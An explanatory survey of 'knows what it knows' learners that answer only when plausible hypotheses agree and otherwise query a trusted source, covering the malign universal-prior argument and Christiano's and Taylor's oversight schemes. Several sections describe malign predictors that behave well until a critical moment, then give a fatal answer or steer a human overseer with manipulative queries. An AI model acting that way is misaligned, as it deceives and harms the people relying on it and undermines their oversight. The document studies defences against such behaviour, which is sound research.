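# Learners that act only when their plausible hypotheses agree, and ask a trusted source otherwise

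## Why a learner might ask instead of predict

An ordinary predictor always returns its best guess, but some machine-learning algorithms can instead pass a question to a person, or to another source their designers trust, and learn from the reply. Learning theorists study algorithms that may answer "I don't know" under the name KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A learner can decide when to ask by keeping a list of the explanations that still fit what it has observed. It answers when all of them give the same answer and asks when they differ.

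Researchers in AI safety took up this rule because a hypothesis might predict well for a long time and then, possibly by design, predict falsely at the one moment when people act on it. The usual ways of combining predictions from many hypotheses offer little protection against this.

### Hypotheses and their weights

Suppose a program is learning to predict how a pharmacist replies when customers ask whether they can take certain medicines together. The pharmacist replies "safe" or "not safe". A hypothesis is a candidate rule or program that predicts those replies. One hypothesis might be that the pharmacist usually replies "not safe" to any combination containing a blood thinner, and another that the pharmacist usually replies "not safe" only to combinations of more than two drugs.

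Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, its share of belief before any data come in. Suppose the blood-thinner rule starts at 0.2 and the more-than-two rule at 0.8. A customer asks about a blood thinner together with one other drug, and the pharmacist replies "not safe". The blood-thinner rule gave that reply a probability of 0.9, and the more-than-two rule gave it 0.1. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the reply, which yields 0.18 and 0.08, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled figures, 0.69 and 0.31, are the posterior weights.

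A second customer now asks the same thing. A Bayes mixture averages the hypotheses by posterior weight, so it gives "not safe" a probability of 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. A MAP (maximum a posteriori) predictor uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, so it gives 0.9. The MAP predictor needs much less compute because it runs one program instead of all of them.

Most guarantees for such learners rest on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis, the one that generates the replies, is in the learner's collection with a prior weight w above zero. If the pharmacist also considers the customer's age and no hypothesis mentions age, realizability fails, and the learner can only shift belief among wrong rules. A very large collection makes the assumption more plausible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes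 a learner that imitates a human demonstrator, assuming only that some known, countable class of programs contains the demonstrator's way of acting. The paper's example is the class of all programs that run in linear time, with shorter programs getting more weight.

### The universal prior and the malign hypotheses in it

The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, goes further and includes every program. It weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string of symbols is the total weight of the programs that print it. A learner that has seen 0101 predicts the next symbol by comparing the totals for 01010 and 01011. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use the universal prior as an ideal of induction.

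This prior favors shorter programs regardless of how long they take to run, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years outweighs a slightly longer one that finishes in a second. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that this allows malign hypotheses, which are programs that predict correctly until a chosen moment and then predict falsely to influence what happens.

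Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument step by step. A universe with simple laws takes very little code to simulate. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. He guessed that the rule, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could grow, and an instruction for reading symbols off the grid might together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. He estimated that the observations behind an important decision would hold at least a million bytes, so the simulated universe adds almost nothing to the length of any program that fits them. Intelligent beings in that universe could work out that its output influences predictions made elsewhere. They could then make the output match what some learner elsewhere observes, build up posterior weight, and use it to make one false prediction that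 serves their ends.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later turns need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because the turn isn't written into the program. The program specifies only the laws and the starting pattern, and the beings arrive at the scheme through their own reasoning.

People still dispute the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) says he had doubted it because he thought the universal prior was a correct way to reason, so if it gave serious weight to interference by simulators, we should too. He changed his mind partly after noticing that the universal prior includes no assumption that its data reach a predictor inside the world. It allows for data from inside a star, for example. A hypothesis about beings who care only about decision-makers picks out the right place with a shorter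 description, which gives it more weight. Wyeth still had many reservations, including that such beings would need to evolve early, command vast computing power and care a great deal about distant worlds, and he guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. One commenter under the post remained unconvinced and expected any attempt to formalise the scenario to fail on one of those obstacles.

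Part of the worry remains even without simulated aliens. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski pointed out that a short piece of inserted code might turn any honest hypothesis into a treacherous one of nearly the same length, and so nearly the same weight. He wrote that nobody knows how to prove that malign hypotheses must be more complex than honest ones. Penalising slow programs doesn't clearly help, since a program can spread the computation it needs for its treacherous turn over a long stretch of ordinary work.

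### One critical question

Suppose the learner that predicts the pharmacist's answers has three hypotheses left. A malign one has posterior weight 0.6, the true one 0.3 and a third 0.1. All three give the pharmacist's answer on every ordinary question. They disagree on only one question, about a combination of drugs that would kill the customer, where the malign hypothesis predicts "safe" and the other two predict "not safe".

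| Hypothesis | Weight before | Prediction on the critical question | Weight after the pharmacist's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 0.6 | safe | 0 |
| True | 0.3 | not safe | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.1 | not safe | 0.25 |

More ordinary data would not have helped, because each ordinary reply multiplies all three weights by the same factor. After a million such replies, the malign hypothesis still has twice the weight of the true one. Under the universal prior, a two-to-one ratio corresponds to a difference of one bit in program length.

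The MAP predictor follows the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and outputs "safe". The Bayes mixture gives "safe" a probability of 0.6, so it also outputs "safe" if it picks the likelier answer, and does so six times in ten if it samples from its probabilities. A careful user might take the 0.6 as a warning, but that warning disappears as the malign hypothesis gains weight. At a posterior weight of 0.99, the mixture would be almost certain of the fatal answer.

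A learner under the consensus rule first forms a plausible set, the hypotheses it still takes seriously. Here the set contains every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least 0.05, which includes all three. On ordinary questions the hypotheses in the set agree, and the learner answers by itself. On the critical question they disagree, so the learner asks the pharmacist instead of answering, and the pharmacist replies "not safe". The reply eliminates the malign hypothesis, and the weights of the other two rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. If each hypothesis had instead given its favoured answer a probability of 0.99, the malign one would have kept a weight of about 0.015, which is still below the threshold for the set.

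### Why a limit on errors is not enough

The Bayes mixture's total error is limited if the true hypothesis is among those it considers. In the simplest case, every hypothesis predicts with certainty and the learner goes with the weighted majority. Whenever the learner errs, hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining weight erred too and are dropped, so after k errors at most 2<sup>−k</sup> of the original weight is left. The true hypothesis never errs, so it keeps its weight w, and k cannot exceed log₂(1/w). For hypotheses that give probabilities, Solomonoff's theorem, as Poland and Hutter (2004) state it in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, limits the mixture's total expected squared error to ln(1/w), however long the learner runs.

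The MAP predictor can make far more errors than the majority vote. Michael Cohen (2021), in the discussion under his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a case in which N hypotheses, each at least as heavy as the truth, become the top-weighted hypothesis in turn, and each errs at its own step. The learner then makes about N errors before it has ruled them all out, and N can be as large as 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's starting weight. If that weight is 2<sup>−100</sup>, the majority vote makes at most 100 errors, while the limit for the MAP predictor is around 10<sup>30</sup>. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that this exponential gap occurs even for very simple hypotheses, such as those describing repeated tosses of a biased coin.

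The pharmacist example fully satisfies the better guarantee. If we take 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the starting weights, the majority vote can make at most log₂(1/0.3) errors, about 1.7, which means one at most. It makes one, and the customer dies. The mixture's squared error is 0.36, which is also within its limit of about 1.2.

The theorem limits how many errors occur but not where they fall. If 100 errors land at random among a million questions, ten of which are critical, the expected number of critical errors is 0.001. If malign hypotheses cause the errors, the learner may get all ten critical questions wrong and still be within the limit of 100. Demski draws the same distinction: a prior can be close to ideal for prediction and still be unsafe for planning, because rare errors can be catastrophic when an adversary selects them. A long trial period doesn't expose the adversary either. A commenter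 on Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) observed that a malicious hypothesis loses weight each time the learner sees it make a wrong prediction, so the attackers would presumably have it predict correctly until late.

### What the consensus rule guarantees

The claim for the consensus rule is about the learner's outputs, not its error count. A malign hypothesis can force the learner to query the trusted source but cannot determine an output, provided the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set and the source is trustworthy.

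The learner outputs an answer only when every hypothesis in the plausible set gives it. The true hypothesis is in the set, so any output matches the true hypothesis's answer, exactly or within the tolerance the rule allows. A malign hypothesis in the set does no harm if it gives the same answer, and if it gives a different one, the learner outputs nothing and lets the trusted source decide. Malign hypotheses that differ on different questions can each force a query, so this protection may require many queries.

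The first condition requires more than realizability, because the true hypothesis must also have enough weight to count as plausible at every step. If the threshold in the pharmacist example is raised from 0.05 to 0.5, only the malign hypothesis remains plausible. No other hypothesis can then disagree with it, so the learner outputs "safe", just as the MAP predictor did. A lower threshold is safer but leads to more queries, because more hypotheses have to agree. Cohen and colleagues advise setting their threshold parameter a few orders of magnitude below w. The designers don't know w, so they have to estimate it.

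Demski slightly relaxes the requirement that the set of hypotheses include the exact truth. If one hypothesis in the set is at least as accurate as all the others and is not malign, malign hypotheses can still only agree with it or block the output. But the set must contain an honest and accurate hypothesis, and it may not if the system can examine only a few candidates.

The trusted source can cause harm by answering wrongly or slowly. If a pharmacist answers the critical question wrongly, the customer suffers the same harm as from a false prediction. The answer also misleads the learner, because it removes the true hypothesis and leaves the malign one to determine later predictions. A slow reply can be harmful when, for example, a car asks its driver to take over in the middle of a bend. Vanessa Kosoy, who sketched a related rule in the discussion under Cohen's post, assumed that querying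 the user cannot make safe behaviour unsafe, but added that this "can and should be questioned". In the same exchange, Christiano asked whether it is safe to wait at all if many well-behaved systems might block at once.

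## Learners that say "I don't know": the KWIK framework

Learning theorists studied the consensus rule before AI safety researchers took an interest in it. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set out the KWIK framework for reinforcement learning in *Knows What It Knows*. A reinforcement learning program's actions determine what data it sees, so it has to distinguish the parts of its environment it can already predict from the parts it must still explore. Christiano and Taylor later adapted the framework to collections of predictors, some good and some bad.

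### The protocol

The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error the learner may make in any answer. The confidence parameter δ is the largest allowed probability that the whole run fails. The learner knows both parameters and its class of hypotheses, H.

1. The environment picks the true hypothesis from H and keeps it hidden. It may pick whichever one is worst for the learner.
2. At each step the environment picks a question, again as unhelpfully as it likes, and shows it to the learner.
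3. The learner returns either an answer or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
4. An answer must lie within ε of the true one. A single answer outside that margin fails the entire run.
5. After a ⊥, the learner sees the trusted source's reply, which may be noisy. After an answer, it sees nothing.

The number of ⊥s must stay within a limit B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the class. Each ⊥ is a query, so B is a query bound. Without this limit, a learner could pass the test by never answering.

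The framework borrows from two older models. In the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, the learner first studies a batch of examples with their answers, then must answer new questions from the same distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary picks the questions, the learner must answer all of them, and the theorist bounds the total number of mistakes. KWIK combines the adversary's questions with PAC's accuracy requirement. The adversary matters because a guarantee that covers only questions like the earlier ones would not cover the unusual question on which a malign hypothesis starts giving harmful answers.

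### The enumeration algorithm and its 999 queries

When the class H is finite and the replies contain no noise, the consensus rule is a KWIK learner, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm. The learner starts with all of H as its plausible set and, after each ⊥, drops every hypothesis whose prediction differs from the reply.

The true hypothesis never contradicts a reply, so it stays in the plausible set. The algorithm answers only when all plausible hypotheses agree, so every answer is correct. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two plausible hypotheses disagree. The reply can match at most one of those two, so each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis. Since the true hypothesis is never removed, the algorithm makes at most |H| − 1 queries.

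Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 20 patrons there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so 379 queries are enough. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible group of patrons might need more than a million.

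The number of queries can still be much larger than the number of mistakes an ordinary predictor makes. If H has 1,000 hypotheses, the enumeration algorithm may need 999 queries, while a majority vote with equal weights, called the halving algorithm, makes at most nine mistakes (log₂ 1,000, rounded down). Each of those mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, but a query may eliminate only one. When all 1,000 hypotheses start with equal weight, w is 1/1,000, so the worst-case number of queries grows roughly as 1/w and the worst-case number of mistakes as log₂(1/w). The query bound of Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner also rises as w shrinks.

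For some hypothesis classes, any KWIK learner may have to query almost as many times as there are hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hypotheses, each of which says "yes" to a different input and "no" to all the others. The environment shows the inputs one at a time, and the reply to each of the first 999 is "no". The learner must query on each of these, because any new input could be the one with the "yes". After 999 queries, it knows that the last input is the right one. The halving algorithm can answer "no" every time and make at most one mistake.

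In 2010 Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that the limit of |H| − 1 is exact if every group of two or more hypotheses has some question on which exactly one member disagrees with the rest. A set of malign hypotheses that each deviate on a different question has this structure, so each deviation forces a query, and the reply removes only the hypothesis that deviated.

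Other classes are much easier to learn, and size alone doesn't determine how hard a class is. Suppose each hypothesis gives the distance from any place on a map to one unknown point. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, but three queries are enough to find the right one. The first reply puts the point on a circle, the second leaves at most two candidates, where two circles cross, and the third identifies the point if the three places queried aren't in a line. Even before the third query, the learner can answer correctly for any place on the line through the first two, because it is equally far from both candidates.

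### Asking for accuracy and asking to save labels

A KWIK learner resembles an active learner, a program that requests answers only for selected examples because answers take time or money to obtain. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that the enumeration algorithm appeared independently in active learning research, since saying "I don't know" amounts to requesting an answer.

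Unlike a KWIK learner, an active learner may guess the labels it doesn't request. It chooses its queries to learn as much as possible from few labels. Suppose a customer brings a combination of drugs so rare that nobody will ever ask about it again. An active learner would learn almost nothing from the answer, so it has little reason to query, even if its hypotheses disagree. A KWIK learner whose hypotheses disagree must query, because a guess could be wrong.

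Li and colleagues make the same distinction for selective sampling, a family of algorithms that request labels at random with a probability that changes over time. Proofs about these algorithms bound the expected number of mistakes and the expected number of requests, but KWIK requires that, with high probability, the learner never makes a mistake. Li and colleagues left open whether such algorithms could be modified to meet this requirement.

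### Noisy replies

So far, a single reply has been enough to refute a hypothesis, but real sources are less consistent. Suppose the pharmacist's answer about one borderline combination depends on who is at the counter, and is "not safe" with a fixed probability p. The learner now has to predict p, but each query returns only one reply.

Li and colleagues treat this as learning the bias of a coin. The algorithm returns ⊥ a fixed number of times, takes the fraction of "not safe" replies, and predicts that fraction from then on. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to be from its expected value, (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) queries are enough. To be within 0.05 of p with 99% confidence, the learner needs about 1,060 queries. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number, while reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 460.

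Choosing between noisy predictors takes more queries. Suppose two predictors estimate how likely the pharmacist is to say "not safe", and one of them is accurate to within ε/4. If their estimates differ by at most ε, the learner returns the average, which is off by at most 3ε/4. Otherwise, it queries the pharmacist. One reply isn't enough to tell which predictor is wrong, because a predictor that gave "safe" a probability of 0.3 may still be accurate when the reply is "safe". The learner therefore adds up each predictor's squared errors on the disputed questions and drops the worse one after (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) of them. With ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence, as before, that is about 18,000 disputed questions. For k predictors, disagreements lead to on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) queries, on top of those each predictor needs for its own learning.

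Noise increases the number of queries even more in linear regression. Li and colleagues illustrate the noise-free case with a program that looks for the cheapest route through a network. Each link has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. On its first trip, the program sees that a link with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and a link with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A link with features [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2, whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between the other two. The program cannot work out the cost of [0, 0, 1], so it returns ⊥ there, and once it has seen that cost it can calculate every other. With d features and no noise, it needs at most d queries. An ordinary regression might settle on weights of [1, 1, 1], which fit both costs from the first trip. It would then estimate the cost of the cheapest route as 14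 instead of 12 and keep taking a route that costs 13.

When the costs include random error, the limit on "I don't know" answers rises from d to order d³/ε⁴, leaving out logarithmic factors. For three features and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 270,000 instead of three. Balsubramani reports a much lower limit, of order d/ε², for an adversary that fixes its questions in advance. That limit isn't guaranteed when the learner's answers influence what people ask next.

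### Bayesian predictors as KWIK learners

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) showed that a Bayes mixture can also serve as a KWIK learner. The program predicts the next symbol in a sequence using K hypotheses with equal prior weights. A hypothesis is plausible if its posterior weight has never fallen below δ/K. At each step, the program outputs the mixture's prediction if every plausible hypothesis's prediction is within ε of it, and otherwise returns ⊥. It sees the next symbol in either case.

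This works because the true hypothesis is unlikely to drop out of the plausible set. It drops out only if the probability of the observed data under the mixture ever exceeds 1/δ times their probability under the true hypothesis. The ratio of these two probabilities starts at 1 and behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game that is at best fair, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

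Lattimore and colleagues measure the difference between two predictions by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. With that measure, the number of queries is at most of order (K/ε) ln(K/δ). With the more familiar total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two predictions give to the same event, the bound is of order (K/ε²) ln(K/δ), which matches the best earlier result. The constants are large enough that with 1,000 hypotheses, a permitted gap of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the bound is about 46 million queries, compared with 999 when replies are free of noise. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the bad dependence on K arises only when one hypothesis at a time differs from the mixture, as with the single-point concepts. They suspected that their program would need fewer queries in practice than its predecessor,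 which discards no hypothesis until it has seen a set number of samples that distinguish it from the others.

Their analysis also covers infinite collections of hypotheses, with 1/w in place of K. Since w is usually unknown, Lattimore and colleagues suggest either choosing a value that is surely small enough, which takes on the order of (1/w) ln(1/w) queries, or lowering the value slowly. They left the analysis of that problem to future work. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the number of queries is around 10<sup>32</sup>.

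### Trading mistakes for queries

Many of these queries are needed because the learner must never make a mistake. Sayedi and colleagues asked how many queries a learner needs if it may make up to k mistakes and sees the true answer after every question.

With one permitted mistake, their algorithm counts how many plausible hypotheses give each answer. It answers with the majority if the minority has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise it queries. Each query before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| such queries. If the majority is wrong, only the minority remains, and the enumeration algorithm then makes fewer than √|H| further queries. The total is at most 2√|H| queries. For k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1)|H|<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>.

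Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, a person must start at the bottom and try every floor in turn. A second egg allows larger steps, because if the first breaks, the second can be used to test the floors skipped in the last step.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible deterministic algorithm for any hypothesis class. When its hypotheses disagree, the algorithm calculates how many more mistakes and queries an adversary could force after each of its three options ("yes", "no" and ⊥), and takes the option with the smallest worst case.

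| Mistakes permitted | Queries, Sayedi and colleagues | Mistakes and queries together, Zhang and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

For 1,000 threshold rules, such as "safe up to a dose of t" for 1,000 values of t, the figures in the last column are exact. Allowing one mistake removes more than 95% of the queries. That may be a very good trade-off for credit card fraud checks, one of Zhang and Chaudhuri's examples.

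Accepting a mistake to save queries is a bad trade if a malign hypothesis may be behind the mistake. Suppose the learner has 1,000 plausible hypotheses, may make one mistake, and receives the critical question about the fatal combination. Of the 1,000, 980 are malign and predict "safe", while the true hypothesis and 19 others predict "not safe". The learner ignores minorities smaller than √1,000, or about 32, so it outputs "safe". The customer dies, though the learner has made only the one mistake it was allowed. The learner saves queries by ignoring small minorities, and on the critical question the true hypothesis may be in one.

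*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) studies learners that incur one penalty for a wrong answer and another for abstaining. It treats KWIK as the case where the penalty for a wrong answer is infinite and the penalty for abstaining is finite, so no number of saved queries makes up for a mistake. Designers who knew which questions were critical could allow mistakes only on the others, but recognising a critical question in advance may be as hard as answering it.

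Allowing a learner some mistakes is less dangerous when the algorithm controls which kind it makes. Sayedi and colleagues give an example that can easily be adapted to a pharmacy. Suppose there are n drugs, and a purchase is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one dangerous drug, but the learner doesn't start out knowing which drugs are dangerous. If the purchase contains a drug it knows to be dangerous, it answers "not safe". If it knows every drug in the purchase to be harmless, it answers "safe". If one drug is unknown and the rest are harmless, it queries, and the reply shows whether that drug is dangerous. If two or more are unknown, it guesses "not safe", and if that is wrong, it learns that all of them are harmless. Mistakes and queries together never exceed n, and every mistake is a safe purchase labeled "not safe". This protection depends entirely on the assumption that danger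 comes from single drugs. If two drugs are harmless separately but deadly together, the learner will answer "safe" for the pair once it knows that each is harmless alone.

### When no hypothesis is true

Every guarantee so far relies on realizability. Without it, all the plausible hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the learner has only two hypotheses about the pharmacist. One predicts "not safe" if the purchase includes a blood thinner, and the other predicts "not safe" if it includes more than two drugs. The pharmacist actually says "not safe" if the purchase includes a blood thinner or the customer is a child.

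| Question | Blood-thinner rule | More-than-two rule | Learner's output | What the pharmacist would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, aspirin | safe | safe | safe | not safe |
| Adult, blood thinner and painkiller | not safe | safe | ⊥ | not safe |
| Child, aspirin and cough syrup | safe | already dropped | safe | not safe |

The learner answers the first question wrongly without asking, because both rules agree. It asks about the second question, and the reply eliminates the more-than-two rule. With only one hypothesis left, the learner never asks again, and it will answer "safe" for every child who isn't buying a blood thinner.

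When answers are yes or no, the learner also can't discover that the true hypothesis is missing. Li and colleagues note that the enumeration algorithm can detect this if no hypothesis survives the replies, but under their protocol at least one always does. The learner queries only when its hypotheses disagree, so either reply will match at least one of them. To reveal the problem, someone would have to show the learner replies it hadn't asked for, for example by checking a random sample of its answers.

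The definition of KWIK makes this failure harder to notice. If the true hypothesis is outside H, the query bound must still hold, but the answers no longer have to be accurate. A learner with the wrong hypotheses therefore stops asking after about as many queries as one with the right ones, and an observer can't tell them apart by counting queries. Li and colleagues listed the case where no hypothesis in H is true among their open problems. Balsubramani explains that requiring every answer to be accurate makes no sense in that case, so any theory of it needs a weaker requirement.

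Theorists call learning without realizability "agnostic". For numerical answers, Zhang and Chaudhuri credit Szita and Szepesvári (2011) with KWIK-style algorithms that tolerate some departure from realizability. A small change to the enumeration algorithm gives an idea of what such a learner can guarantee. Suppose the pharmacist recommends a dose in milligrams, and the best hypothesis in H is always within 5 mg of the pharmacist's figure. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has stayed within 5 mg of all the replies, so it never drops the best one. It queries whenever two plausible hypotheses differ by more than 10 mg, and otherwise outputs the midpoint of their range.

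The pharmacist's reply can't be within 5 mg of two predictions that are more than 10 mg apart, so each query still removes at least one hypothesis and the limit is still |H| − 1 queries. When the learner answers with the midpoint, the best hypothesis's prediction is at most 5 mg from that midpoint and at most 5 mg from the pharmacist's answer. The learner's answer is therefore within 10 mg of the pharmacist's, which is twice the best hypothesis's largest error. The designers need to know that largest error, and the guarantee is weak if it is large. If the best hypothesis is off by as much as 1 mg for adults and 500 mg for children, the learner's answers are guaranteed only to be within 1,000 mg of the pharmacist's.

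A yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, with no such middle ground. Zhang and Chaudhuri assume instead that the truth differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l questions. They prove that a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to make an unlimited number of queries, even if H contains a single hypothesis. Suppose that hypothesis always predicts "safe" and l is 1, so there may be one exception. The learner is then allowed no mistakes, so it has to query on every new question, since any of them might be the exception. If every reply is "safe", the exception could still come next, and the queries never end. They prove the same result for randomised learners, so answering only with some probability doesn't help.

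If the learner is allowed l or more mistakes, the number of queries becomes finite again. For 1,000 hypotheses and one exception, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula caps the total number of mistakes and queries at about 5,400 if the learner is allowed one mistake and about 110 if it is allowed three. In the pharmacy example, though, the exception could be the fatal combination.

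## Christiano's and Taylor's schemes for a mixture of good and bad predictors

A KWIK learner can see what each hypothesis on its list predicts. Paul Christiano asked how designers could use a strong predictor that comes without such a list, if a person has time to check only a tiny share of its answers. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, responded with a version of the consensus rule.

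### One human answer for 100,000 questions

In *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, Christiano imagines a system that predicts how a certain person would answer questions. It answers N = 100,000 questions a day, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable, and the designers want as few bad days as possible.

Christiano scores predictors by log loss, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p when the predictor gave probability p to the person's actual answer. A predictor that gave the answer probability 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/1,024 loses ten. He assumes that some algorithm, GoodEnough, always predicts acceptably. He also assumes that any predictor is acceptable if its expected loss over a day's questions is less than one bit above GoodEnough's. The designers lack GoodEnough but have Predict, whose total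 loss on any sequence of questions is at most R bits above GoodEnough's. A Bayes mixture meets this condition if it includes GoodEnough as a hypothesis with prior weight w of at least 2<sup>−R</sup>, which is about 1/1,000 in his example, where R = 10.

The naive strategy is to ask the person a random question each day. On a bad day, Predict's total expected loss over the 100,000 questions is at least one bit above GoodEnough's, so its expected excess on a random question is at least 1/100,000 of a bit. The total excess over all days can't be more than 10 bits, so the expected number of bad days is at most N·R, or 1,000,000, which is about 2,700 years.

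Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than min{2<sup>R</sup>, N} bad days, which is about 1,000 here. His worst case is a set of equally probable models that each make one idiosyncratic prediction. Suppose Predict averages 1,024 models, of which one is always right and each of the others is wrong about a different question. If the same 100,000 questions come up every day, each day's human answer exposes at most one wrong model. While m wrong models remain, Predict gives the right answer a probability of m/(m + 1) on each of m questions, so its excess loss for the day is m log₂(1 + 1/m) bits. This is at least one bit until the last wrong model is gone, so there may be 1,023 bad days. The formula includes N because a person who answers a different question each day can get through a short list in N days.

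A bound of 1,000 is achievable if Predict keeps an explicit distribution over hypotheses and puts at least 1/1,000 of it on hypotheses about as good as GoodEnough. Each day, the system looks for the question its hypotheses disagree on most and asks the person that question. In the simplest case, there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them good, and no noise. A day can then go badly only if the hypotheses disagree somewhere, so the argument that limits the enumeration algorithm to 999 queries also limits this system to 999 bad days.

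N doesn't appear in that bound, which mattered to Christiano because he was most interested in cases where N is enormous. For example, a person who wants to know how many 100-bit prime numbers start with 10 might ask the system how many start with 100 and how many start with 101, and those questions may need splitting again. With a separate question for every string of up to 100 bits, N is about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A bad prediction far down this tree of questions can spoil the answer at the top, because the system may foresee it when predicting the answers above.

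### Opaque predictors

The standard method needs access to the hypotheses, which a general prediction algorithm may not provide. A trained neural network, for example, outputs probabilities but not a list of plausible hypotheses.

Suppose Predict gives "safe" a probability of 0.5 for some combination of drugs. The pharmacists on duty may be evenly split, in which case GoodEnough would also output 0.5 and Predict would learn almost nothing from a reply. Or Predict may give equal weight to two rules, one that gives "safe" a probability of 1 and one that gives it 0, in which case a single reply would rule out one of the rules. Predict's output is the same in both cases. Christiano wants to find questions where Predict's loss is much larger than GoodEnough's, but he saw no clear way to estimate that gap from Predict alone.

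Christiano considered having Predict generate questions that it would answer badly. If it finds one, training on the reply makes rapid progress. If such a question exists but Predict fails to find it, the failure is also informative, though perhaps exponentially less so, which is where his 2<sup>R</sup> comes from. The idea runs into the same difficulty, because nobody can tell a badly answered question from one whose answer is hard to predict. He would accept strong assumptions, such as a GoodEnough that can foresee which questions Predict will get wrong, but he required any solution to work against adversarial errors. He allowed that the problem might be impossible to solve.

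### Answering questions as they arrive

Taylor considered a simpler version in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system has n separate predictors, or hypotheses. The designers know that one of them is good but not which one, and the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". The opacity problem does not arise in this version because the system has access to each predictor's output.

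Taylor worried about the search for disputed questions. A malign predictor could match the person on every ordinary question and disagree only on a page of text that would manipulate whoever read it. A search for the sharpest disagreement would find that page and show it to the person. The malign predictor would then have determined what the person reads, and eliminating it afterwards may come too late. Active learners have a milder form of this problem even when no predictor is malign. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes that they may end up asking people "weird" questions instead of informative ones, and mentions the partial fix of asking only questions drawn from a realistic model of what comes up.

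Taylor's refinement drops the search.

1. A question arrives, and the system must answer it before it sees the next one.
2. The system compares the predictions of those predictors that have scored well so far.
3. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, outputs the person's answer, and scores every predictor on how well it predicted that answer.
4. If they agree, it outputs the consensus prediction.

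A malign predictor can influence whether the person sees a question, since it can disagree whenever it likes, but it can't control which questions are in the stream. The manipulative page reaches the person only if it turns up there by itself. Taylor thought that a question which comes up naturally is unlikely to be bad to ask, "if the rest of the system is set up correctly". Each wrong prediction on a disputed question also lowers the predictor's score, so it can't force queries forever.

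Much depends on her condition about the rest of the system. An outsider can submit manipulative text as a question, and a single malign predictor can then get it shown to the person. The system's outputs may also shape what people ask next, and a malign predictor may be able to nudge those outputs within the permitted tolerance.

The 1,024 models from Christiano's worst case show what the refinement gains and what it costs.

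| Strategy | What determines the question put to the person | Bad days | Human answers until no wrong model is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random question each day | chance | about 750,000 on average | about 750,000, one a day |
| Most disputed question each day | the models' disagreements | up to 1,023 | 1,023, one a day |
| Taylor's rule | the incoming stream | 0 | 1,023, all on the first day |

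Taylor's rule has no bad days because the system never outputs a disputed prediction. But it exceeds Christiano's limit of one human answer a day by a factor of a thousand on the first day, and the system may have to stop and wait for a reply at an inconvenient time.

Taylor did not prove that the system would ask few questions. She hoped for a bound that grows not much faster than linearly and pointed to KWIK as the nearest existing theory. The KWIK bound for k noisy predictors grows as k ln k, which is close to what she hoped for when the list is short. Arbital illustrates the design with 100 experts and adds that KWIK guarantees are hard to obtain beyond small finite sets of experts and classes of linear predictors. A list long enough to include a good model of a human would be far outside that range.

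### Inductive ambiguity

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda of eight problems by Taylor, Yudkowsky and two co-authors. The first problem, inductive ambiguity identification, is to build a system that notices when its training data leave the answer to a new question open, and asks the user only then.

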